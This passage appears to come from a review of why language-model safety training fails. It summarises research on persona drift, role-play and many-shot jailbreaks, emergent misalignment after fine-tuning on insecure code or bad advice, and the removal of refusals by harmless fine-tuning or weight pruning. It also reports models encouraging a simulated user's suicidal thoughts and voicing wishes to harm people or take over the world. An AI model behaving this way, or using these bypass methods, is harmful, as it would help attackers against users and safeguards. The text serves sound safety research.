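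Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, using behaviours such as agreeableness. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. As they added more text typical of the copy to the chat model's prompt, its output became more like the copy's. The shift took about three sentences, and a safety prompt delayed it by about one. The estimated β was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to select.

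The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its result depends mainly on the assumption about β, which the experiments support only for a stand-in and for behaviours much milder than helping with a serious crime. The equation alone is no evidence that a network contains separate characters, since any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. The theory makes one useful prediction, that small pieces of context should add up. Testing whether they do so by changing the model's character requires a way to measure that character.

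### An axis for the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions in every role and as themselves. The researchers discarded responses that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

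They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, and the roles fell in a similar order along it, with correlations between models above 0.92. The default assistant was very close to the professional end of this direction but somewhere in the middle of the other leading ones.

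This suggested a simpler definition, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis:

v = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name and developer, but after steering it introduced itself as a human programmer with over a decade of experience. The axis also seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added it to two base models, their descriptions of themselves shifted towards helpful human occupations such as therapist and consultant.

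The evidence linking the axis to safety came from 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. These drew harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end substantially reduced harmful responses but only slightly increased refusals, and only in some models. Usually the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked how to disrupt a polluting business, it suggested a boycott instead of sabotage. So the assistant end of the axis seems to reflect a general tendency to respond harmlessly, which includes refusing.

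### Conversations that cause drift

A model can leave the assistant end without being assigned a role. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model close to its default. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away.

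The results only weakly support the mixture theory's suggestion that drift should build up as evidence accumulates. The content of the latest user message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, because users write their messages in light of the conversation so far. But these models seem to give the current message much more weight than it would have in a simple tally of evidence.

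A model can quickly return to the assistant persona. In one example, the researchers instructed Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it began answering unethical requests. After they asked it a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations moved back into the assistant's usual range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although the instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation.

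The researchers measured how drift affects safety by combining 2,750 opening turns, each with a role and an unrelated question, with 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, and responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default therefore makes harmful behaviour possible, and the new character influences whether it happens.

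### Limiting the drift

If drift causes harmful output, preventing the drift should reduce it. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which applies the following rule at every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation, ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 8, the rule moves an activation at 5 up to 8 and leaves one at 10 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

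Capping cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised the scores slightly. The researchers chose their settings using these same tests, so the result may look slightly better than it should. Since the prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

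Capping also helped in conversations that contained no attack. In one long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, it identified the same messages as signs of serious distress. In another conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality, but it responded more cautiously with capping. These are individual examples with simulated users, but they show that drift can affect people who aren't trying to get harmful output.

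This is good causal evidence that something along the axis affects safety, but it's less clear that the persona is responsible. The axis is the difference between ordinary answers from a safety-trained model and answers given in character, so it may also include tone, formatting and caution. In the broker example, Qwen was still willing to play the role after capping, but it now refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. So a model can accept a role without losing the assistant's limits, and it may still be the assistant while it plays the character.

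All three models were open-weight, did not reason before answering, and were not among the strongest available. It is not known whether reasoning models drift in the same way.

### Effects of the perceived user

Whether a model refuses also depends on how it represents the user. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, studied how Llama 2 13B Chat responds to harmful requests from different kinds of user. The model refused every request in a standard harmful set, so they rewrote the requests to be less blatant and held back 100 for testing. The model answered, or indicated that it would answer, 39% of these.

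Most antisocial descriptions of the user in the prompt made the model answer less often, but "curious" was the only favourable description that significantly increased how often it answered. The researchers suspect that the model discounts people's praise of themselves.

Steering had a larger effect. A vector for each trait was computed from pairs of answers to questions about the user's character, then added or subtracted in a middle layer. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a vector for refusal itself raised it only to about 42%. Around a tenth of the rewritten requests had turned out harmless, and steering barely changed how the model handled those, so it wasn't just making the model answer everything.

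The researchers then had the model describe its own activations in words. When they subtracted the "selfish" vector, the model described the requests as having innocent purposes. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as a "fictional study" meant to encourage critical thinking. When they added the vector, the motives it described were more sinister.

This suggests a route to failure other than persona drift. The assistant persona may be fully in place but read the request more charitably, in which case its recognition of harm has weakened. The evidence for this is limited, however. The "selfish" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector, so subtracting it also removes much of what the refusal vector represents. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because subtracting the refusal vector directly had a smaller effect. The outcome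 measure was also noisy, as human raters agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful, with a score of 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The perceived user can also affect how models respond to harmless questions. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a separate study, found 868 cases in which a model answered a question when the prompt didn't describe the user, but responded that it didn't know the answer when the prompt did. One model declined to answer a retiree's factual question about Parkinson's disease, apparently treating it as a request for medical advice. Dependence on who is asking can therefore cause needless refusals as well as harmful answers, so it isn't a safety failure in itself.

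### Training that changes the character

Fine-tuning can change the character across all conversations, whereas context changes it only within one. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some it expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated areas is known as emergent misalignment.

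In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance, was enough to produce the effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

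The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent misalignment can't just be the loss of that training. This version already answered harmful requests before the fine-tuning, but it became generally malicious only afterwards. Evidently, a model can be willing to help with harm without having a malicious character.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after the bad fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o malicious,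 and lowering it made the fine-tuned models much less so. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

The "toxic persona" feature also activates strongly when an attacker asks a model to adopt a persona. This is the most direct link between emergent misalignment and ordinary role-play attacks, because it suggests that training and prompting can evoke the same persona. Personas such as a "bad boy persona" appeared by name in some misaligned reasoning models' chains of thought.

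The change is easy to reverse. The researchers took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. The assistant persona and the misaligned one probably both remained available, and training changed which was the default, since so few examples would be unlikely to rebuild a persona that had been destroyed.

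Later work has strengthened this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the model's internal state before any bad fine-tuning and compares its effects with those of random controls. This answers the objection that researchers who search a misaligned model for features will always find some that look like villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and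 domination.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival interpretation, that fine-tuning on harmful data damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable instead of just selecting a worse one. It proposes to test this by fine-tuning a model on such data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in other personas. If the assistant still turned bad, a change of character would be enough to explain it. The quick recovery in OpenAI's experiments favours the view that fine-tuning changes the default character, though a model might also recover quickly from mild damage.

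These experiments establish that a model's default character is a real property that is fairly easy to change, and that it has causes inside the network that researchers can manipulate. They don't directly show that refusal depends on the assistant persona. Most of the test questions were requests for opinions, everyday advice or ideas, so they measured what the model volunteers, not whether it declines a harmful request.

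### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine these results into a general theory. The three work at Anthropic, and they say the underlying idea is not new. The statement in *the persona selection model* treats all of training as inference about a character. Pretraining gives the model a range of personas. Each example in post-training then acts as evidence about the assistant, raising the weight of characters who would have responded that way and lowering the weight of the others. The result is still a range of possible assistants, and the conversation narrows it further. In symbols, the theory amounts to

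P(persona | training, context) ∝ P(persona) × P(training | persona) × P(context | persona)

This explains emergent misalignment. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than average to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person. The theory also explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

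Inoculation prompting is the most telling case. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned from the same code without becoming broadly malicious. According to Marks and colleagues, writing insecure code on request is evidence of obedience rather than malice. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to behave badly only when asked, and the test questions didn't ask for bad behaviour.

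The theory explains two kinds of attack differently. When a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The assistant persona remains, but the context changes its character. Optimized-text attacks use strings of gibberish, which are not evidence about anyone's character. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit faults in the underlying model to force an agreeable opening to the response, after which a compliant character is the natural continuation. Like shallow alignment, the theory does not itself explain how the attack produces this opening.

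Anthropic's *persona vectors* offer some support for treating training and context alike. These are patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery and making things up. Marks and colleagues report that prompts, examples and fine-tuning can all raise or lower the same vectors, as the theory predicts.

### Objections

A reader objected in the comments on *the persona selection model* that the theory explains results only after they are known. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that the theory predicted that too. One reply was that the training examples don't look careless. About a sixth of them, for instance, open file permissions to everyone for no reason. Another reply was that the training only has to make malice more common than before, even if it remains rare, as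 it does.

That seems right but incomplete, and the reader's main request, for surprising predictions made in advance, is fair. The theory is flexible because someone has to judge what each example implies about a character. As the reader conceded, the bird names are a better case than the code, because it is hard to imagine a modern group of people who would explain them.

Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning on long tasks. A commenter objected that this will gradually distort the assistant until it resembles no character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues accept that more post-training could weaken the theory. They had no sense that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this is only their impression and they did not base it on a measurement.

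The most direct evidence on refusal comes from the same paper. If refusal belonged only to the assistant persona, a model should lose it when writing something other than the assistant's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the beginning of a document about producing a biological weapon, with no chat template and no assistant, and it changed the subject every time. The paper reports that post-trained models in general strongly resist producing certain extremely harmful material, even outside the assistant's turns.

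They also cite research finding that few features exist only in post-trained models, under 1% in one study, but that these often relate to refusal. That fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal direction in OLMo 3 mostly formed after pretraining. So although the assistant's general character seems to draw on personas from pretraining, its refusals may largely have been added later.

Marks and colleagues see several ways to reconcile this with their theory. The assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or training may add something like a content filter, which checks all output regardless of who is speaking. A filter would be a serious exception for refusal, because it would remain in place when the persona changed. Perhaps both exist, and a filter covers the most dangerous subjects, which developers train on most heavily, while refusals in less extreme cases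 depend on the persona. That would explain why one model refuses to continue a weapons document with no assistant present, while another gives unethical financial advice when playing a broker. This is only a guess, though, because the two results come from different models.

### Instruction, gap or change of character

The two-way account can explain a role-play attack as either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. The instruction to play a role may override safety, or safety training may have included few harmful requests made to characters such as a pirate or a crooked broker. The persona view adds another possibility. If goals belong to the character, a different character has different goals, and the aim of avoiding harm is no longer active rather than outweighed.

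On the stricter reading of competing objectives, safety training should fail only when there is a rival instruction, and for as long as that instruction remains. Lu and colleagues' results fit neither expectation well. Models drifted into harmful responses in emotional conversations where nobody had assigned a role, and in the broker example, some refusals returned while the role instruction was still in place. A defender could reasonably reply that pleasing a distressed or deluded user is itself a trained goal, and that an instruction has less influence as newer messages arrive. But using these replies requires knowing how far the model has drifted, which the two-way account provides no way to measure.

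Mismatched generalization is harder to separate from a change of persona. Wolf and colleagues describe the prompts that raise the bad component's weight as outside the good component's distribution but inside the bad one's. This is close to saying that safety training didn't cover those prompts, except that they must also fall inside the bad component's distribution. A harmful request in an unusual encoding may be unfamiliar to every persona, in which case it shifts the odds very little. The persona view therefore predicts that unfamiliarity alone shouldn't be enough, and that the context also has to suggest someone who would comply. Encoded requests got past the models of 2023 without suggesting anyone in particular, so they fit the persona view poorly and mismatched generalization well.

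Measurements of harm recognition don't settle the question either. The persona attack in Chua and colleagues' study suppressed only the refusal signal. That result would be expected if a new character recognized the harm and didn't mind it, but also if the assistant recognized the harm and put the instruction first.

A training experiment could distinguish the explanations better. Researchers could teach a model to refuse harmful requests while fully in character, using half of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles, and then test it on the other half while recording its position on the Assistant Axis. If the problem was a gap in training coverage, the model should learn to refuse while playing a pirate, even far from the assistant end of the axis. If refusal depends on the assistant persona, the model should refuse in the new roles only when its activations move back towards that end.

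## Harmful capabilities suppressed but not removed

Whether or not refusal belongs to a persona, developers have to store it in the model's weights, and safety training seems to change those weights very little. This suggests that safety training adds a small change that blocks harmful behaviour and leaves the underlying ability intact:

W_safe = W + ΔW

If a model keeps everything it needs to produce a harmful answer after safety training, later changes to its weights could undo the suppression. The model would then answer harmful requests even without an adversarial prompt.

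### Bypassing toxic components

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which turns an activation x into

MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) × vᵢ, summed over components i

Each component has a key kᵢ, which determines when the component is active, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the model's internal state. σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Some values make particular words more likely, and the researchers found a group of components that promote swearing and insults. Subtracting the value of one such component from the model's internal state lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic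 text.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic components hardly changed. Many tiny changes across the layers shifted x away from the keys of those components, so they became less active. When the researchers amplified the keys of seven of these components, the score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

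This clearly shows that a behaviour can disappear while the parts of the model that produce it remain. But GPT-2 medium is not a chat model and never learned to refuse, and swearing is much simpler than helping with a crime. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small because DPO penalizes distance from the original model. According to the two-way account, a similar penalty keeps models close to their pretrained behaviour.

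### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues invented an artificial language to study safety training under controlled conditions. Each input pairs a task with an object, and only the combination determines whether the input is safe. In English, for example, "design" is harmless when paired with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They gave small models three kinds of safety training: imitating refusals, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also makes the unwanted answers less likely.

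With all three methods, ΔW had almost no effect on safe inputs and a larger effect on unsafe ones. It moved the activations for unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights barely used, so safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed similar clusters on ordinary English instructions.

The researchers also varied the size of the change by setting the weights to W + αΔW. At α = 0 the model has no safety training, and at α = 1 it has the normal amount. Raising α above 1 made the model trained only to imitate refusals more resistant to attack, without hurting its performance on safe inputs. ΔW is therefore a fairly separate component that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

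They then built attacks to represent each cause in the two-way account. For competing objectives, the input combined a safe task with an unsafe one. For mismatched generalization, the input used a task name that was missing from the safety training, although the model could perform the task. When either attack succeeded, the model's activations resembled those for safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. So in this setting, both causes lead to the same failure inside the model, in which the input doesn't trigger the block.

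Real models seem more complicated. The persona attack in Chua and colleagues' study left the harmfulness signal intact, so the model hadn't simply processed the request as safe.

### How few weights refusal depends on

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the weights that matter only for safety. (This is a different Wei from the lead author of the two-way account.) The researchers scored how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models mattered for refusals and for ordinary answers, then isolated those that mattered only for refusals.

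Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six tests of ordinary ability stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, the independent directions in which a weight matrix acts, had a similar effect.

Isolating the safety-only weights was essential because removing the weights most important for refusals, without checking what else they did, reduced accuracy to about 35%. Refusing a request requires processing its meaning, and the model uses the same processing for other tasks. The 3% is therefore only the part of the refusal mechanism that other abilities largely don't depend on.

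The success rates may be too high because any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues compared judges and showed that this rule can be misleading.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Researchers made these changes deliberately, but ordinary customization can also weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular instruction datasets that weren't designed to cause harm. They trained on each dataset once, then tested the models on 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. The table gives the share of requests that received the worst harm score.

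| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful data did far more damage, raising the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8% after 100 examples. But a company that wants a better customer-service model has no reason to expect a loss of safety and may not test for one. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

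Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on Alpaca. They either updated all the weights or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

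| Model and method | Measure | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | Harmful responses | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, all weights | MMLU score | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | Harmful responses | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, LoRA | MMLU score | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | Harmful responses | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
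| Qwen, all weights | MMLU score | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | Harmful responses | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, LoRA | MMLU score | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The effects of training all the weights are large but hard to interpret. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely above chance on MMLU, so it had lost much more than its refusals. The LoRA results for Llama show a fairly specific loss of safety. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, harmful responses rose from 2.4% to 44.8%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points. But Qwen lost very little safety with LoRA, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the training method.

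More safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues gave Llama about 10,000 further examples of refusals, which cut harmful responses to zero. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. In a version given only 256 extra refusals, the rate reached 85.7%.

### Does compact mean fragile?

If only a small share of the weights matters for safety, it may seem obvious that further training would break it. But a small mechanism is also a small target. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, state this objection as a theorem. Suppose a model has n weights and safety depends on d directions among them. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, the share of the squared movement that fell in the sensitive directions would be about

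d / n

A model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions has about one sensitive direction for every 7 million weights. By this reasoning, training the model on maths problems should almost never affect its refusals.

Springer and colleagues reply that training doesn't move weights at random. For a short training time t, the movement is approximately

−t × g + (t²/2) × Hg

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g points away from the sensitive directions, Hg may point into them. The movement into those directions then grows with t², and because the harm grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the harm by sixteen.

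This explains how unrelated training could damage safety after seeming harmless at first. But the theorem assumes that Hg points into the sensitive directions to some minimum degree, and the researchers didn't measure whether it does, because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. The loss of safety, which they call inevitable, is inevitable only where this assumption holds.

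Their experiments tested a simpler idea, that damage depends on how much the changes to the weights overlap with the sensitive directions. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets, including the kind of bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets generally produced more overlap, with one exception. With LoRA, damage and overlap had no clear relationship. Not every dataset caused harm. On a five-point scale, Llama's average harm score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems.

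If fine-tuning removes refusals by overwriting safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by freezing the weights most important for refusals and fine-tuning the rest on Alpaca. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
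|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing the safety weights helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but had little effect after 50, even though it covered many times more weights than the 3% removed in the earlier experiment. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old mechanism. A model needs the small group of safety weights to refuse, but it can stop refusing even when those weights don't change.

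Other methods still take advantage of compactness. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one that uses the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights to define a safety subspace, then adjusts fine-tuning updates that move too far from it. A method can also protect the model's behaviour instead of particular weights, as the constraint on a response's first few tokens does.

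Another ability that is nearly as compact as refusal held up better under fine-tuning, which also suggests that compactness isn't enough to explain fragility. By one estimate from Guo and colleagues, refusal depended on about 8 important directions per weight matrix, and answering science questions on about 11. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller drop than the collapse in refusals.

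Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to sharpness, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of the desired response. After fine-tuning, sharpness in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. However, they calculated sharpness from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which is normally small when a model is almost certain to refuse and larger when it isn't. Losing refusals could therefore have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse.

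*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other candidate explanations, including shallow alignment, similarity between the fine-tuning and safety data, and an effect that Ji and colleagues call elasticity. On the elasticity view, a disturbed model quickly returns to its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. These could all contribute, and most don't depend on safety being compact.

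### What survives when refusals disappear

Refusals that fine-tuning has removed are easy to restore. After training a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful responses back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. So few examples seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch which requests to refuse, so the model probably still had most of what it needed to refuse them. Scores on general ability tests were mostly stable after the repair, but multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model has also started refusing harmless requests.

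They also looked inside a fine-tuned Llama model just before it wrote its first word. The signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose further. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning on harmful data.

Two other experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* are less convincing. In one, starting the response with a refusal phrase cut harmful responses from 59.6% to 2.1%. The paper takes this as evidence that the model's safety knowledge had survived, but a refusal opening has much the same effect on base models, which have had no safety training.

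In the other, the researchers copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. They concluded that the last layer causes the change in behaviour. But that layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would have this effect even if the change began in an earlier layer.

### Unlearning and filtered training data

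If safety training leaves harmful abilities in place, developers could instead try to delete them or prevent the model from learning them. Unlearning aims to delete them, but its effects often seem shallow. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, it blocked abilities in the same way as other safety training, but more strongly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo them.

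An alternative to suppressing harmful capabilities is to filter the pretraining data. Researchers tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. They measured the result with biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

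The filtered models did much worse on these questions but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens) of fine-tuning on text about the filtered subject, more than ten times what the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Circuit breaking worked about as well at first, but it quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no such effect on the filtered models. We would expect this if circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place and filtering prevents most of it from forming.

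A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't much for someone who already has the skill and equipment. They expect the cost of collecting good data to be the larger obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make.

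Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models weren't consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a dangerous technique depends on precise facts from a few documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime does not.

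Filtering leaves the model without some dangerous knowledge but doesn't teach it to refuse, so it isn't a more durable form of safety training. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so it's unclear how well the results apply to chat models.

### A third cause, or a conflict spread over time?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization explain why a fixed model refuses some inputs but not others. Harmless fine-tuning changes the model while the request stays the same, so on the stricter reading of the two causes, neither applies. The same was true of the earlier example of a model compressed to fit on a phone. Safety training had reduced Llama's harmful responses to zero, but after harmless fine-tuning it answered plain harmful requests.

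Competing objectives could still apply if the conflict is spread over time. Qi, Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the loss: a tension between being helpful and being harmless, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned because later training doesn't practise it. Standard fine-tuning minimizes

−Σ log P(response | prompt), summed over the new examples

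This objective has no term for safety. If the new examples all show a model following instructions, training on them keeps strengthening compliance but not refusal. That would be a conflict between goals, even though developers trained the model on them at different times.

The damage should depend on whether the new data push the model towards compliance if conflict is the main cause, whereas any large enough change to the model might cause it if forgetting is. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least similar to that of harmful training data. Training on them still raised harmful responses to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Another method of choosing low-conflict examples gave 66.7%. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but reducing it doesn't prevent the loss. Conflict may also contribute to the remaining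 loss, because even the low-conflict examples show a model following instructions.

The Wikipedia result is a better test in that respect, because an encyclopedia article contains no user to obey. Training on Wikipedia still eroded circuit breaking, which looks more like forgetting than a conflict between helpfulness and safety. But the experiment measured suppressed knowledge in models that had never learned to refuse, so it may not apply to refusals.

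Adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data should help if the cause is forgetting, but it helps only partly. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. They suggest that training a model to imitate refusals may not fully replace the original safety training, which also used human preferences.

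Both processes probably contribute, but erosion by later training is best treated as a third cause because it needs different fixes. Extra coverage before release did not prevent it in Llama, and balancing goals better in the original training would not add a safety term to the next developer's objective. Whoever does the later training has to protect refusals during it or restore them afterwards. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can cause this failure by accident, while someone chatting with a hosted model can't cause it.

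## Testing the explanations against the same failures

Every explanation of safety failure predicts that models will sometimes give harmful answers, so researchers can't distinguish the explanations by looking at the answers alone. They might be able to by measuring four things inside an open-weight model: harm recognition at the end of the request, the refusal signal at the last template tokens, the model's position on the Assistant Axis (the persona measure), and its divergence from the base model at each position in the response.

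The table compares five explanations: failed harm recognition, failed refusal execution, a change of persona, shallow alignment, and erosion by later training. Reliance on the chat template has no separate entry because it is an explanation of where refusal execution fails, so it leads to the same predictions as failed execution. Erosion applies only to the last row. Few papers give predictions for all these cases, so most entries are inferences from how each explanation works. "Normal" means the same as for a plain harmful request that the model refuses.

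| Failure | Harm recognition | Refusal signal | Persona measure | Divergence by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in a poorly covered language | Failed recognition: weak. Others: normal | Weak under all | Persona change: away from the assistant. Others: normal | Shallow alignment: low after the first few tokens. Others: no firm prediction |
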